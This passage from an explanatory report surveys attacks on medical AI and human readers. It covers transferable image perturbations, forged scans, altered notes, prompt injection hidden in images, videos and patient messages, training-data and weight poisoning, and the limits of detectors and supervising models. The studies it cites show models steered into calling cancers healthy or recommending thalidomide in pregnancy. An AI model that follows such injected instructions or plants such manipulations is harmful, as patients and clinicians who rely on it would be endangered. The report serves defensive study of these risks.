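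Hospitals cannot solve the problem by telling staff to distrust AI, because AI advice usually helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the advice does more good than harm unless the AI is wrong about three-quarters of the time. Students gained 13.0 points from correct advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, which puts their break-even point at an AI error rate of about 58%. Clinicians who rely on a tool because it has served them well are behaving sensibly, but they are also easier to mislead on the rare occasion when someone has attacked it.

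A system could instead withhold answers flagged as likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians, most of them hospital doctors. Each decided how to treat nine patients with acute respiratory failure from their records and chest X-rays. All the clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them either to see all of the AI's predictions or to see a message that the model was leaving some of the decisions to them.

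| On conditions where the AI was generally wrong | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the second group also included more physicians and older clinicians. A hospital that withholds a model's prediction after detecting a perturbation may therefore still leave some patients untreated, particularly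 if its staff are new to the tool.

Overruling a machine also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment, outside medicine, in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. People corrected fewer of the system's mistakes when corrections required extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. A hospital that makes radiologists write a justification whenever they disagree with the model may therefore discourage them from correcting its mistakes.

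Showing clinicians how reliable each piece of advice is may work better. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained serious errors. To set expectations, researchers told one group how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. That group also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw the recommendations alone. The true difference could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings came from three other language models, so they would offer less protection against an attack that misled those models as well.

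## Why some deceptions carry over between machines and people

An attacker who cannot examine a hospital's model can often deceive it with an image designed to deceive a different model. The tendency of such inputs to also deceive other models, or people, is called transfer. Transfer to people is much weaker than transfer between models, but researchers have produced it in the laboratory. A hospital's model cannot catch a clinician's mistake if the manipulation that caused the mistake also deceives the model.

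### Transfer between models

Two models need only slight agreement for an attack to transfer. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example, who moved 50,176 pixels by 2 levels each, computed those changes on a stand-in model. The target's weights are also 0.01 or −0.01, but their signs match the stand-in's at only a share *p* of the pixels. The target's score then changes by:

2 × 0.01 × 50,176 × (2*p* − 1)

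If the signs match only by chance, *p* is 0.5 and the changes cancel out. If they match at 60% of the pixels, the target's score rises by about 201, far more than the 4.5 or so that random noise of the same strength would typically cause.

Models tend to be fooled by the same altered images when they have learned from similar images, have the same architecture or share pretraining (an earlier round of training on a large general collection, such as everyday photographs). Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) tested all three factors in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, using photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and images of lymph-node tissue. Their attacker could not query the target model and could change each pixel by about 2.5 levels out of 255. The table shows the target's AUROC, which falls below 0.5 when diseased images mostly score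 lower than healthy ones.

| Target and stand-in | Retina | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained on photographs** | | | |
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same training images | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, same training images | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Not pretrained** | | | |
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
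| Same architecture, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same training images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, different training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Pretraining on photographs made attacks on the retina and chest models much more effective, even when the architectures differed, but it made attacks on the lymph-node tissue models less effective. It had not improved accuracy on tissue either, so Bortsova and colleagues suggest that models share more weaknesses when they retain more of what they learned in pretraining. That explanation fits the results for all three kinds of image, though three is a small sample.

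Attacks were also weaker when the stand-in model was trained on different images from the target model, even though both sets came from the same collection. Earlier black-box tests on medical models, including those by Finlayson and colleagues, assumed that both models had identical training data. Those tests may therefore overstate the threat from an outsider who cannot obtain a company's private data.

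Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems rely less on standard architectures, public data and pretraining. But without pretraining, the retina model's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.86 on unaltered images. A clinic using the model without pretraining would therefore make more misdiagnoses, even if nobody attacked it.

Many developers have since begun building medical tools on foundation models, large general networks that serve as the base for many tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, used one such network to compute a single faint noise pattern and added it to new images of bowel tissue. The network's accuracy at sorting the images into nine tissue types fell to 12%, about what random guessing would achieve. The same pattern reduced the accuracy of six other foundation models, including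 Virchow2 (from 97% to 26%) and Prov-GigaPath (from 96% to 49%).

These models learned from pathology slides rather than everyday photographs, so strong transfer between them is consistent with Bortsova and colleagues' explanation. Such transfer also means that two tools from different companies could fail on the same image. The pattern is more useful for sabotage than for fraud, because it spread the wrong answers over many tissue types and a fraudster usually needs a particular diagnosis.

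### Images that also mislead people

An attack that transfers to more models is not necessarily harder for people to notice. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested altered images on four models and found that the number of models an image deceived was largely unrelated to how noticeable people found the alteration. Getting people to misread the image is a different and harder task.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed perturbations to deceive ten image-recognition models at once. They blurred the models' input to imitate the human eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of its gaze. People saw each photograph for less than a tenth of a second, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes with these perturbations than with the same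 ones turned upside down. In another test, neither label was correct; for example, a photograph of an aeroplane had a perturbation towards "dog". People still chose the intended label more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make the photographs harder to see.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a much larger effect, produced using models that resist perturbations. Developers usually make such models by adversarial training, which means training them on perturbed images with the correct labels. Invisible noise no longer changes the model's classification easily, so a successful attack has to alter something the model still relies on and people can also see, such as the shape of an ear or the texture of a wing. Changes computed with ordinary models hardly affected people's answers.

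*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a third experiment, which used smaller changes and had no time limit. Participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph and chose, for example, the one that looked more like a cat.

| | Elsayed and colleagues | Gaziv and colleagues | Veerabadran and colleagues |
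|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 38 people | Online raters | About 390 people in each of three experiments |
| Exposure | 63 or 71 milliseconds | 200 milliseconds | No limit |
| Size of change, out of 255 levels | 32 per pixel, or 40 when neither label was correct | About 20 on average | 2 to 16 per pixel |
| Choice | Two labels | Nine kinds of animal | Two versions of one photograph |
| Effect | 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with the upside-down perturbation | About 90% no longer reported the original animal; 60% reported the intended one (chance: 11%) | At 2 levels, 52% of choices favoured the version the models predicted (chance: 50%) |

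The first effect size comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, who appear to have reanalysed the 2018 responses. The average of 20 levels is converted from the limit Gaziv and colleagues set, which applied to the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel. With colour values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 values could not exceed 30. That allows a typical change of 30/√150,528, or 0.077, per value, which is about 20 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

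None of the three experiments tested clinicians or used medical images. Their largest effect came from changes about eight times as big as those Bortsova and colleagues used against medical models. If a photograph of a dog gains enough bird-like features that most people report a bird, the change resembles forged evidence more than invisible noise.

The smaller changes had much less effect. Elsayed and colleagues found that their images generally did not deceive people who had unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues reported a later test with 50 such people, who made errors 8.9% of the time with the upside-down perturbation and 13.5% with the upright one, perhaps because the upright one covered useful details. Participants in Veerabadran and colleagues' own experiments seldom misidentified an image when asked directly what it showed, even at 16 levels. An effect as small as a slight preference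 between two versions of a photograph is unlikely to change a radiologist's report, except perhaps in a case that was already close.

Psychologists also disagree about how much such experiments show. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict which label a machine will give to a strange image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* counters that people may be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. In its experiments, agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels. The upside-down perturbations address part of this criticism, but radiologists do not choose between two labels an experimenter has picked.

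An attack tailored to one viewer's brain might be more effective. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from neurons in macaques' visual systems and used a model to design nearly imperceptible image changes for the next day. The changes strongly raised the activity of the chosen neurons. The experiment measured neural activity, not what the monkeys perceived, and preparing such an attack on a radiologist would require similar recordings.

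### Tests with medical images

Image changes guided by perturbation-resistant models can be medically meaningful to people. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used such models to exaggerate the diagnostic features of skin lesions and bowel tissue, then trained novices on the altered images, starting with easy ones. When later tested on unaltered skin images, these novices chose the correct diagnosis from four options 47% of the time, compared with 38% for novices trained on ordinary images. Exaggerating the features without selecting easy images raised accuracy to 45%, so the changes themselves helped people learn.

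Someone could in principle use the same method to make a harmless mole look malignant, but Talbot and colleagues wanted to help learners and did not test this. They also noticed that strong changes tended to turn harmless moles into smooth, uniform blobs, so a perturbation that people can learn from may alter the image's medical content.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with trained readers, in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*. They combined a diffusion model with two classifiers, one ordinary and one perturbation-resistant, to add signs of diabetic eye disease to images of healthy retinas or remove them from images of diseased ones. The resistant classifier steered the changes towards features that looked like disease. Experts, including ophthalmologists, could not tell the resulting retinal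 photographs from real ones and could classify them about as well, but they recognised altered cross-sectional scans of the retina more often than chance.

The software altered each photograph until the classifier's answer changed, so these photographs probably come close to deceiving a clinician and a model together. But they are forged evidence, so the study does not show that an invisible perturbation can mislead an ophthalmologist. It also does not show that the forgeries would deceive a model the software had never used, because the software had full access to the classifiers.

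### Does a more human-like model share more human errors?

These experiments suggest a trade-off. A model that relies on the features clinicians use should be harder to deceive with invisible noise, but a forgery that imitates those features may then deceive both the model and the clinicians. An ordinary model that relies on other features might flag the forgery because those features are missing.

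The trade-off is real only if training a model to resist perturbations makes it rely on the features clinicians use. Clinicians' errors must also come from those features, rather than from tiredness or misplaced trust. The ordinary model must also do better than the resistant one against the same forgeries, or a hospital would lose nothing by switching to the resistant model.

The evidence is mixed on whether resistant models use the same features people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 strange images of animals and vehicles, each designed to make two resistant models disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two models' answers. Each of the four models matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), even on images where all the people agreed.

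That result is less damning than it sounds, because every choice had to match one of the two disagreeing models, so the average across the four was bound to be 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one model was clearly closer to people than the others, but none was. Better evidence comes from 17 other resistant models that were not used to make the images. They matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

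Among those 17, the models that were more resistant to perturbations did not agree more closely with people. But Reznik and colleagues did not include ordinary models, so some resistance could still bring a model somewhat closer to human judgement than none. The images also had no correct answer, so the study could measure shared opinions but not shared mistakes.

Models can gain human-like features in other ways. Makino and colleagues trained networks on blurred mammograms, which made them less dependent on fine detail that radiologists ignore. The clearest medical sign of a trade-off comes from MedScope-4B, which Gurram and colleagues trained to rely on visible lesions. It was deceived by erased lesions far more often than the commercial models were. But its training did not target resistance to noise, and the commercial models tended to report findings that were not there, which may explain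 part of the difference.

Ordinary models, however, have offered little independent protection against convincing forgeries. Mirsky and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues forged cancers that deceived ordinary diagnostic models about as often as those models detected real ones. A hospital that kept a model vulnerable to noise to catch forged tumours would probably gain very little. The more certain drawback of making models resistant to noise is lower accuracy, and Ilanchezian and colleagues report that accuracy fell considerably in their resistant classifiers.

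Resistant models may also share weaknesses with each other. According to *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025), attacks on resistant models required much larger changes to the images but transferred reliably to other models, especially resistant ones. A hospital that uses one resistant model to check another should therefore test whether the same images deceive both.

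### Deceptions that might work only on clinicians

No known attack has clearly deceived clinicians but not an independent, reliable diagnostic model. The erased lesions come closest, since commercial models flagged some that specialists did not, but those models missed most of them and produced many false positives. In experiments on automation bias, wrong advice misleads clinicians, but researchers rarely test an independent model on the same images.

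Haste might cause a person to make errors that a model would not, but Elsayed and colleagues' experiments with briefly shown images do not demonstrate this. Their perturbations also deceived two models not used to design them, between 57% and 89% of the time, so a hurried person and a model could fail together. A manipulation that directs attention is a better candidate for deceiving only the person. For example, a forged rib fracture might occupy a busy radiologist, who then overlooks a small, real nodule. A nodule detector that examines the whole lung would still have a good chance of marking the nodule.

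A false referral could have a similar effect without any change to the scan. Doctors reasonably combine what they see with what they know about the patient:

odds of cancer after the scan = odds before × how many times more common the finding is in patients with cancer

Suppose a faint shadow is four times as common in patients with cancer as in those without. For a patient who had a 20% chance of cancer before the scan, the shadow raises the chance to 50%. If a forged referral makes the same patient look low-risk, with a 2% chance, the shadow raises the estimate to only about 8%, and the radiologist, reasoning correctly from false information, may decide not to investigate. A model that receives only the scan gives the same score in both cases, so a mismatch between its score and the radiologist's decision could prompt someone to check the referral.

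Radiologists also differ in how they see the same image. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* tested this by asking them to adjust simulated tumours to match ones they had just seen, and to rate how real authentic and generated CT lesions looked. Each radiologist had a distinct and consistent pattern of misperception that differences in attention alone could not explain. An attacker who knew one radiologist's pattern might be able to exploit it, but the resulting image might not deceive another radiologist or a model.

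## Altered notes, hidden instructions and poisoned training data

Much of what clinicians and models read is text. In Chang and colleagues' survey of US health workers, 64.2% named electronic health record features as a place where AI is used. Many of these features rely on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and generate text in response. An attacker can alter the information in a note, hide an instruction that affects only the model, or corrupt the text the model learns from.

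| Who is deceived | Example with text |
|---|---|
| Both | Someone deletes a penicillin allergy from a discharge note. The doctor prescribes penicillin, and the model raises no objection |
| Model only | A referral letter contains an instruction too faint to see. The doctor reads the letter correctly, but the model's summary leaves out a tumour |
| Clinician only | A note gives a false kidney result. The doctor relies on it, but the model also receives the laboratory's own record and reports the mismatch |
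| Neither | A forged note recommends an absurd dose, and both reject it |

The model avoids the error about the kidney result only because it has information the doctor did not use. If both had only the note, and the false result were plausible for that patient, neither would have reason to doubt it.

### False statements in a note

Changing a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg adds one character but could kill the patient, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its medical effect. Typed text also lacks the scanner noise and tissue texture of medical images, so a manipulation detector may be unable to flag a plausible false sentence from the text alone.

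Yadav and Yadav (2026), in *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, tested whether people could recognise doctors' sick notes that AI had altered. They recruited 123 people online and kept the 116 who passed an attention check. The participants imagined they were teaching assistants deciding whether to excuse students from an exam, and knew that some notes might be altered. Each judged three altered and three unaltered notes. They flagged only 125 of the 348 altered notes (35.9%).

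They also flagged about 152 of the 348 unaltered notes (44%), so they were more suspicious of the originals than of the altered notes. This may be partly because the originals were templates from the internet, some with placeholder names such as John Doe, which the AI replaced with realistic names. The researchers used only alterations in which they had found no mistakes, so people would probably catch more of the alterations that contain mistakes.

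These participants were not clinicians, and they judged whether a document looked genuine, whereas a doctor uses a note to decide on treatment. A doctor may notice that a drug does not suit the diagnosis, and can ask the patient or call the colleague who signed the note. But nobody warns doctors that a particular day's notes may include forgeries. The experiment is better evidence about universities and employers, which often accept sick notes after a quick look, than about hospitals.

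Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested language models on a different problem, false medical content. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease, and counted how often six models elaborated on the invention as if it were real. The rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the models. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o performed best, and the warning cut its rate from 53% to 23%.

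A larger study by some of the same researchers used real discharge notes, to which physicians had added one false recommendation. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that 20 models, when asked to identify false or invented content, accepted the false recommendation nearly half the time. They were much better at rejecting health myths from social media. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, several models accepted a note's advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet drink cold milk. Larger models generally did better. Across all the material, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%.

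A model with enough medical knowledge could in principle reject cold milk as a treatment for bleeding, or recognise that a disease doesn't exist. It would have much more trouble detecting a false statement that a patient has no penicillin allergy, because the statement doesn't conflict with general medical knowledge. These experiments therefore probably understate how easily an attacker could deceive a model about an individual patient. None of them gave the same altered notes to clinicians and models, so they don't show how often the same note would mislead both.

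### Instructions hidden in records and images

A language model receives its instructions and the material it should analyse as one combined input, and can treat part of the material as an instruction. In a prompt injection attack, someone adds instructions to that input for the model to follow. These may be in a scan, a letter or a web page that the model looks up. If they are too small or faint to notice, or in a part of the file that the screen does not display, the clinician sees an ordinary document.

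Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tried this on four models that read both images and text. They used 18 medical images of confirmed cancers and added instructions to describe the organ as healthy. They put the instruction in the written prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it.

| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it | Attack success rate |
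|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate is roughly the increase in missed cancers, so it leaves out cancers a model would have missed anyway. GPT-4o was among the better models on unaltered input but the easiest to steer, so a hospital can't judge a model's resistance to attack from its diagnostic accuracy.

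Some of the instructions were in large, clear type that any radiologist would see. Faint text worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. It was much less effective on the Claude models, and Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of the cancers with faint text, compared with 69% with clear text. Clusmann and colleagues describe the faint and tiny text as not obvious to people, but report no test of this on clinicians. A clinician who overlooked the text would still see the cancer, since the attack does not remove it.

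Patients who ask a chatbot for advice have less protection. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who changes a patient's message on its way to the model. The attacker sometimes added invented guidelines or research that favoured a dangerous treatment. Three small commercial models together made unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%) with the attack, and in 4 of 108 without it.

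Lee and colleagues then tested three leading models with a message from a pregnant patient. The attack was meant to make them recommend thalidomide, a drug that can cause severe birth defects. It worked on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five attempts and on Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. Five attempts per model give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but they show that leading models of late 2025 could be made to recommend a drug whose danger in pregnancy is among the best known in medicine.

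A hidden instruction is more dangerous when the resulting advice is plausible, because the clinician may then trust the model and make the same mistake. Some simulated attacks promoted thalidomide for pregnant women, which almost any doctor would reject. Others promoted red ginseng to people with diabetes or high blood pressure, and a busy doctor might accept that advice.

Models that analyse video are also vulnerable. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 clips of operations and endoscopies, with tasks such as finding bleeding or a forgotten surgical sponge. The table shows the share of correct answers without an attack, with misleading text in the prompt, and with a misleading label displayed throughout the clip.

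| Model | No attack | Text in the prompt | Label in the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

A surgeon could read the label in the video and see that it was wrong, so Zhang and colleagues also tried labels that looked like ordinary text from the equipment. On clips with visible bleeding, these disguised labels lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 93%, while the conspicuous label lowered it to 77%. Both kinds of label lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%.

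Asking the models to explain their reasoning did not reliably expose the attack. When the models described the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before answering, the false label also corrupted those descriptions. A surgeon who read the explanation without watching the video might find it consistent with the wrong answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than its predecessor and occasionally warned that a label did not match the video, so newer models may be harder to steer. The newest models in these three studies date from 2025, so the reported failure rates may not hold for models released in 2026.

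### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt a model before it is used on any patient, by planting false material in its training data. This is called data poisoning. The model may then give a harmful answer even when the clinician gives it an authentic record that passes a provenance check. One successful attack could affect every hospital that uses the model.

Chang and colleagues think that researchers who collect data and build widely used models are among the people best placed to poison training data. Outsiders may also be able to do so, because developers train language models on internet text that nobody has fully checked. However, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that prompt injection is often the more pressing risk for tools that retrieve documents or act on their own. An injection takes effect as soon as the tool reads the text,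 while a poisoner has to wait for someone to train a model on the poisoned data.

Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated a poisoning attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team works, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase at 4.8% for prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

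The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, the public question sets that developers use to compare models. These benchmarks cover many topics, and an attacker needs to corrupt only a few. If 3 questions out of 1,000 concern the drug an attacker has chosen, a model that gets all three wrong loses at most 0.3 percentage points. A drop that small would be easy to miss, but the model could endanger patients who take that drug.

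Someone with access to a finished model can achieve a similar result without changing its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes planting false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that downloads a model from an unofficial source therefore can't rely on good test scores to show that nobody has altered it.

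### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues caught most of the harmful answers by comparing them with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between terms. For example, it might link metformin to type 2 diabetes with the relation "treats". In outline, a check of this kind has four steps:

1. Software finds the medical terms in the model's answer, such as the names of drugs and diseases.
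2. It turns each claim into a link between two terms, for example "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes".
3. It searches the graph for that link, allowing for different names for the same drug or disease.
4. If it finds no match, it flags the claim as possible misinformation, so that a person can review the answer or the system can withhold it.

The check works because the attacker controlled the model's training text but not the graph. A poisoned model may state a false claim fluently and support it with invented research, but this doesn't add the missing link to the graph. For the same reason, the check could catch some effects of prompt injection, such as a recommendation of thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy.

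In Alber and colleagues' simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. That 81.3% depends on how much of the test content was harmful. If half of the passages were harmful, the check also flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 10 of every 1,000 answers at a hospital were harmful, the check would produce about 9 correct alerts and 209 false ones per 1,000 answers. It would then be more useful for choosing answers for a second look than for blocking them automatically.

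Checking against even a perfect graph would miss some errors, because the graph contains general medical knowledge rather than facts about each patient. If a forged note hides a penicillin allergy, the model may recommend penicillin for an infection that penicillin treats, and the check will find a valid link between the two. The check would also miss a tumour that a hidden instruction made the model leave out of a summary, because the summary would contain no false claim to look up. A simple graph may also lack doses, or the conditions under which a treatment is safe.

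A correct recommendation of a new treatment, by contrast, looks false until someone updates the graph. Frequent updates from published papers would help, but they could also let an attacker add false claims. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether someone could use AI-generated text to corrupt graphs built from the medical literature. If the same false papers entered both the graph and the model's training data, the check would confirm their false claims.

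### Can one language model check another?

Hospitals could instead use a second language model to review the first one's answers. This can work when the first model makes the mistake. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* describes an AI system that sometimes invented patients' statements or test results. A second model screened its output and blocked 532 of 728 inventions (73%). The remaining 196 still affected the diagnosis in about 70% of the simulated cases, because most cases contained several inventions.

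Even without an attacker, a language model can be a poor judge of another model's output. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* tested how well six models detected invented content in summaries written for radiologists. The models' judgements agreed only weakly with those of experts. The models missed some invented content and flagged some content that was not invented.

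An attack on text that both models read is harder to catch. Clusmann and colleagues tested a second copy of each model as a supervisor, which searched the image for malicious content and could replace the first copy's answer with its own. This check failed for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Reka Core. The supervisor examined the same image, so the hidden instruction could steer it too. Telling the model to behave ethically also failed for those three, but it cut the attack's success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

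A model from another company might have different weaknesses, but many models have trouble recognising altered text. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 500 patient cases, each with two versions of a medical guideline, one authentic and one with a single harmful or misleading change. The models chose the altered version 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

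The models did worst on the changes most likely to hurt patients. They chose the altered guideline in 61.7% of cases when someone had removed a drug warning, compared with 43.8% when the altered version contained an open command to prefer it. Missing text may be harder to notice than a suspicious sentence, much as radiologists had more trouble with removed tumours than with added ones. In two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation was that the two guidelines were equivalent.

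The order of the guidelines mattered more than which model was choosing. The models picked the first guideline 72.7% of the time. They were right in 82.3% of cases when the authentic version came first and 36.7% when it came second. A hospital could ask a model twice, reversing the order the second time, and accept the answer only if the model chose the same guideline both times. But at these rates, a typical model would identify the authentic guideline both times in no more than about 37% of cases.

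*When Helpfulness Backfires* finds that models go along with illogical medical requests even when they know enough to recognise the mistake. A model that checks another model's recommendation might therefore do better if it answers a narrow question, such as whether two drugs are safe together, without seeing the document that led to the recommendation. A hidden instruction in that document could then reach the second model only if the first one copied it into its answer.

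With that separation, the second model sees only the answer and can't check it against the patient's record, so it might approve a summary that leaves out a tumour. If it also sees the record, it can find the omission but is exposed to the hidden instruction. If the record itself is false, for example because someone has deleted an allergy, the second model will make the same mistake even without a hidden instruction, unless it has another source of information about the patient.

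*The Model Knows Better* (2026) aims to defend systems that combine several medical models, a problem researchers are still working on. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) argues for placing safety controls in the software that coordinates the models, rather than expecting a model to recognise injected text. For example, the software could prevent a model that has read an outside document from changing a prescription until a clinician approves the change. The clinician would need to check the original record first, because the model's summary may contain the attacker's error.

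## Detectors built to recognise manipulation

A manipulation detector can catch a forged tumour that deceives both a radiologist and a diagnostic model, because it checks for traces of editing rather than signs of disease. Software that fills in a piece of lung calculates values that a scanner would otherwise have measured, so the result may be slightly too smooth or have the wrong grain. A detector can learn to recognise these traces, but the total variation distance between the distributions of forged and authentic images limits how well it can perform.

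Methods for detecting manipulated photographs work poorly on medical scans. In *Back-in-Time Diffusion*, Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues (2024) explain that a camera's sensor leaves a uniform noise pattern, so a patch with a different pattern is suspicious. A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and software reconstructs each slice from them, which leaves uneven noise even in an untouched scan. Two detectors of spliced photographs had AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.73 when the researchers tested them on forged CT and MRI scans.

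Researchers have therefore begun to build detectors for particular kinds of scan. *The K-Space Signature* (2026), for example, describes an MRI detector that breaks a scan down into frequencies, from coarse patterns to fine detail, to distinguish the traces left by a scanner from those left by an image generator.

### Learning from labelled forgeries

The most direct method is to train a classifier on images labelled as authentic or forged. Solaiyappan and Wen (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*, did this with lung scans altered by CT-GAN, software built by Mirsky and colleagues. On whole slices, five neural networks did little better than guessing, with accuracies of 43% to 61%. After the researchers cropped each slice around the tumour and added rotated, flipped and shifted copies, the networks reached 95% to 99%.

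Those figures are based on only 106 tampered images, all from one generator, and the extra copies add little information about what forgeries look like. Cropping also requires knowing where to look. An added tumour is an obvious place to crop, but Solaiyappan and Wen acknowledge that a removed one leaves nothing to crop around.

Later collections are much larger. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) presents MedForensics, a set of 116,000 images, half of them produced by 12 generators. It covers ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides, MRI, CT and X-ray. The researchers built their detector on CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on 400 million captioned images, and added small networks that examine texture at several scales and the relations between neighbouring pixels. The detector also compares each image with 16 authentic and 16 generated examples before classifying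 it.

The detector classified 91.6% of test images correctly on average, from 83.4% for X-rays to 98.9% for ultrasound. The best of seven other detectors reached 71.8% after training on the same images. Three medical specialists also judged 50 real and 50 generated images of each kind in their field.

| Images | Specialist | Specialist's accuracy | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray | Radiologist | 72.3% | 89.8% |
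| Tissue slides | Pathologist | 74.1% | 95.8% |
| Endoscopy | Gastroenterologist | 68.5% | 92.0% |

The detector had an advantage because it had trained on thousands of images from the same generators. Its result on tissue slides may also overstate its ability. The generator for those slides had learned from a collection of only 165 images, so Li and colleagues added real slides from a larger collection. Most of the 5,000 real slides therefore probably came from the larger collection, which the generator had not learned from, and the detector could have learned to tell the two collections apart.

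Li and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 real images of the retina and 1,000 fake ones from a new generator. It classified 86.6% correctly, and 88.7% after the researchers gave it a few labelled examples. They report no test against an adaptive attacker, who would design images to evade the detector.

In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether a detector could recognise fakes from new generators. They trained it on 23,000 authentic CT slices and 23,000 slices from one generator, then tested it on ten generators, nine of them new. The detector separates broad anatomy from fine detail and looks for unusual frequency patterns, such as the streaks that generators often leave. Its average accuracy was 96.0%. Its average precision, which would be 100% if every fake scored higher than every authentic image, was 99.96%. Most of its mistakes therefore probably came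 from a threshold that suited the training generator better than the others. A hospital would have no examples from an unknown generator to help it correct the threshold.

The detector could have achieved such high scores partly by recognising which collection a slice came from. All the authentic slices came from one collection, CT-RATE, but some of the forged slices came from another, LIDC, after software had added tumours to the scans or removed them. A fairer test would compare edited scans with untouched scans from the same hospitals.

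### Learning only from authentic scans

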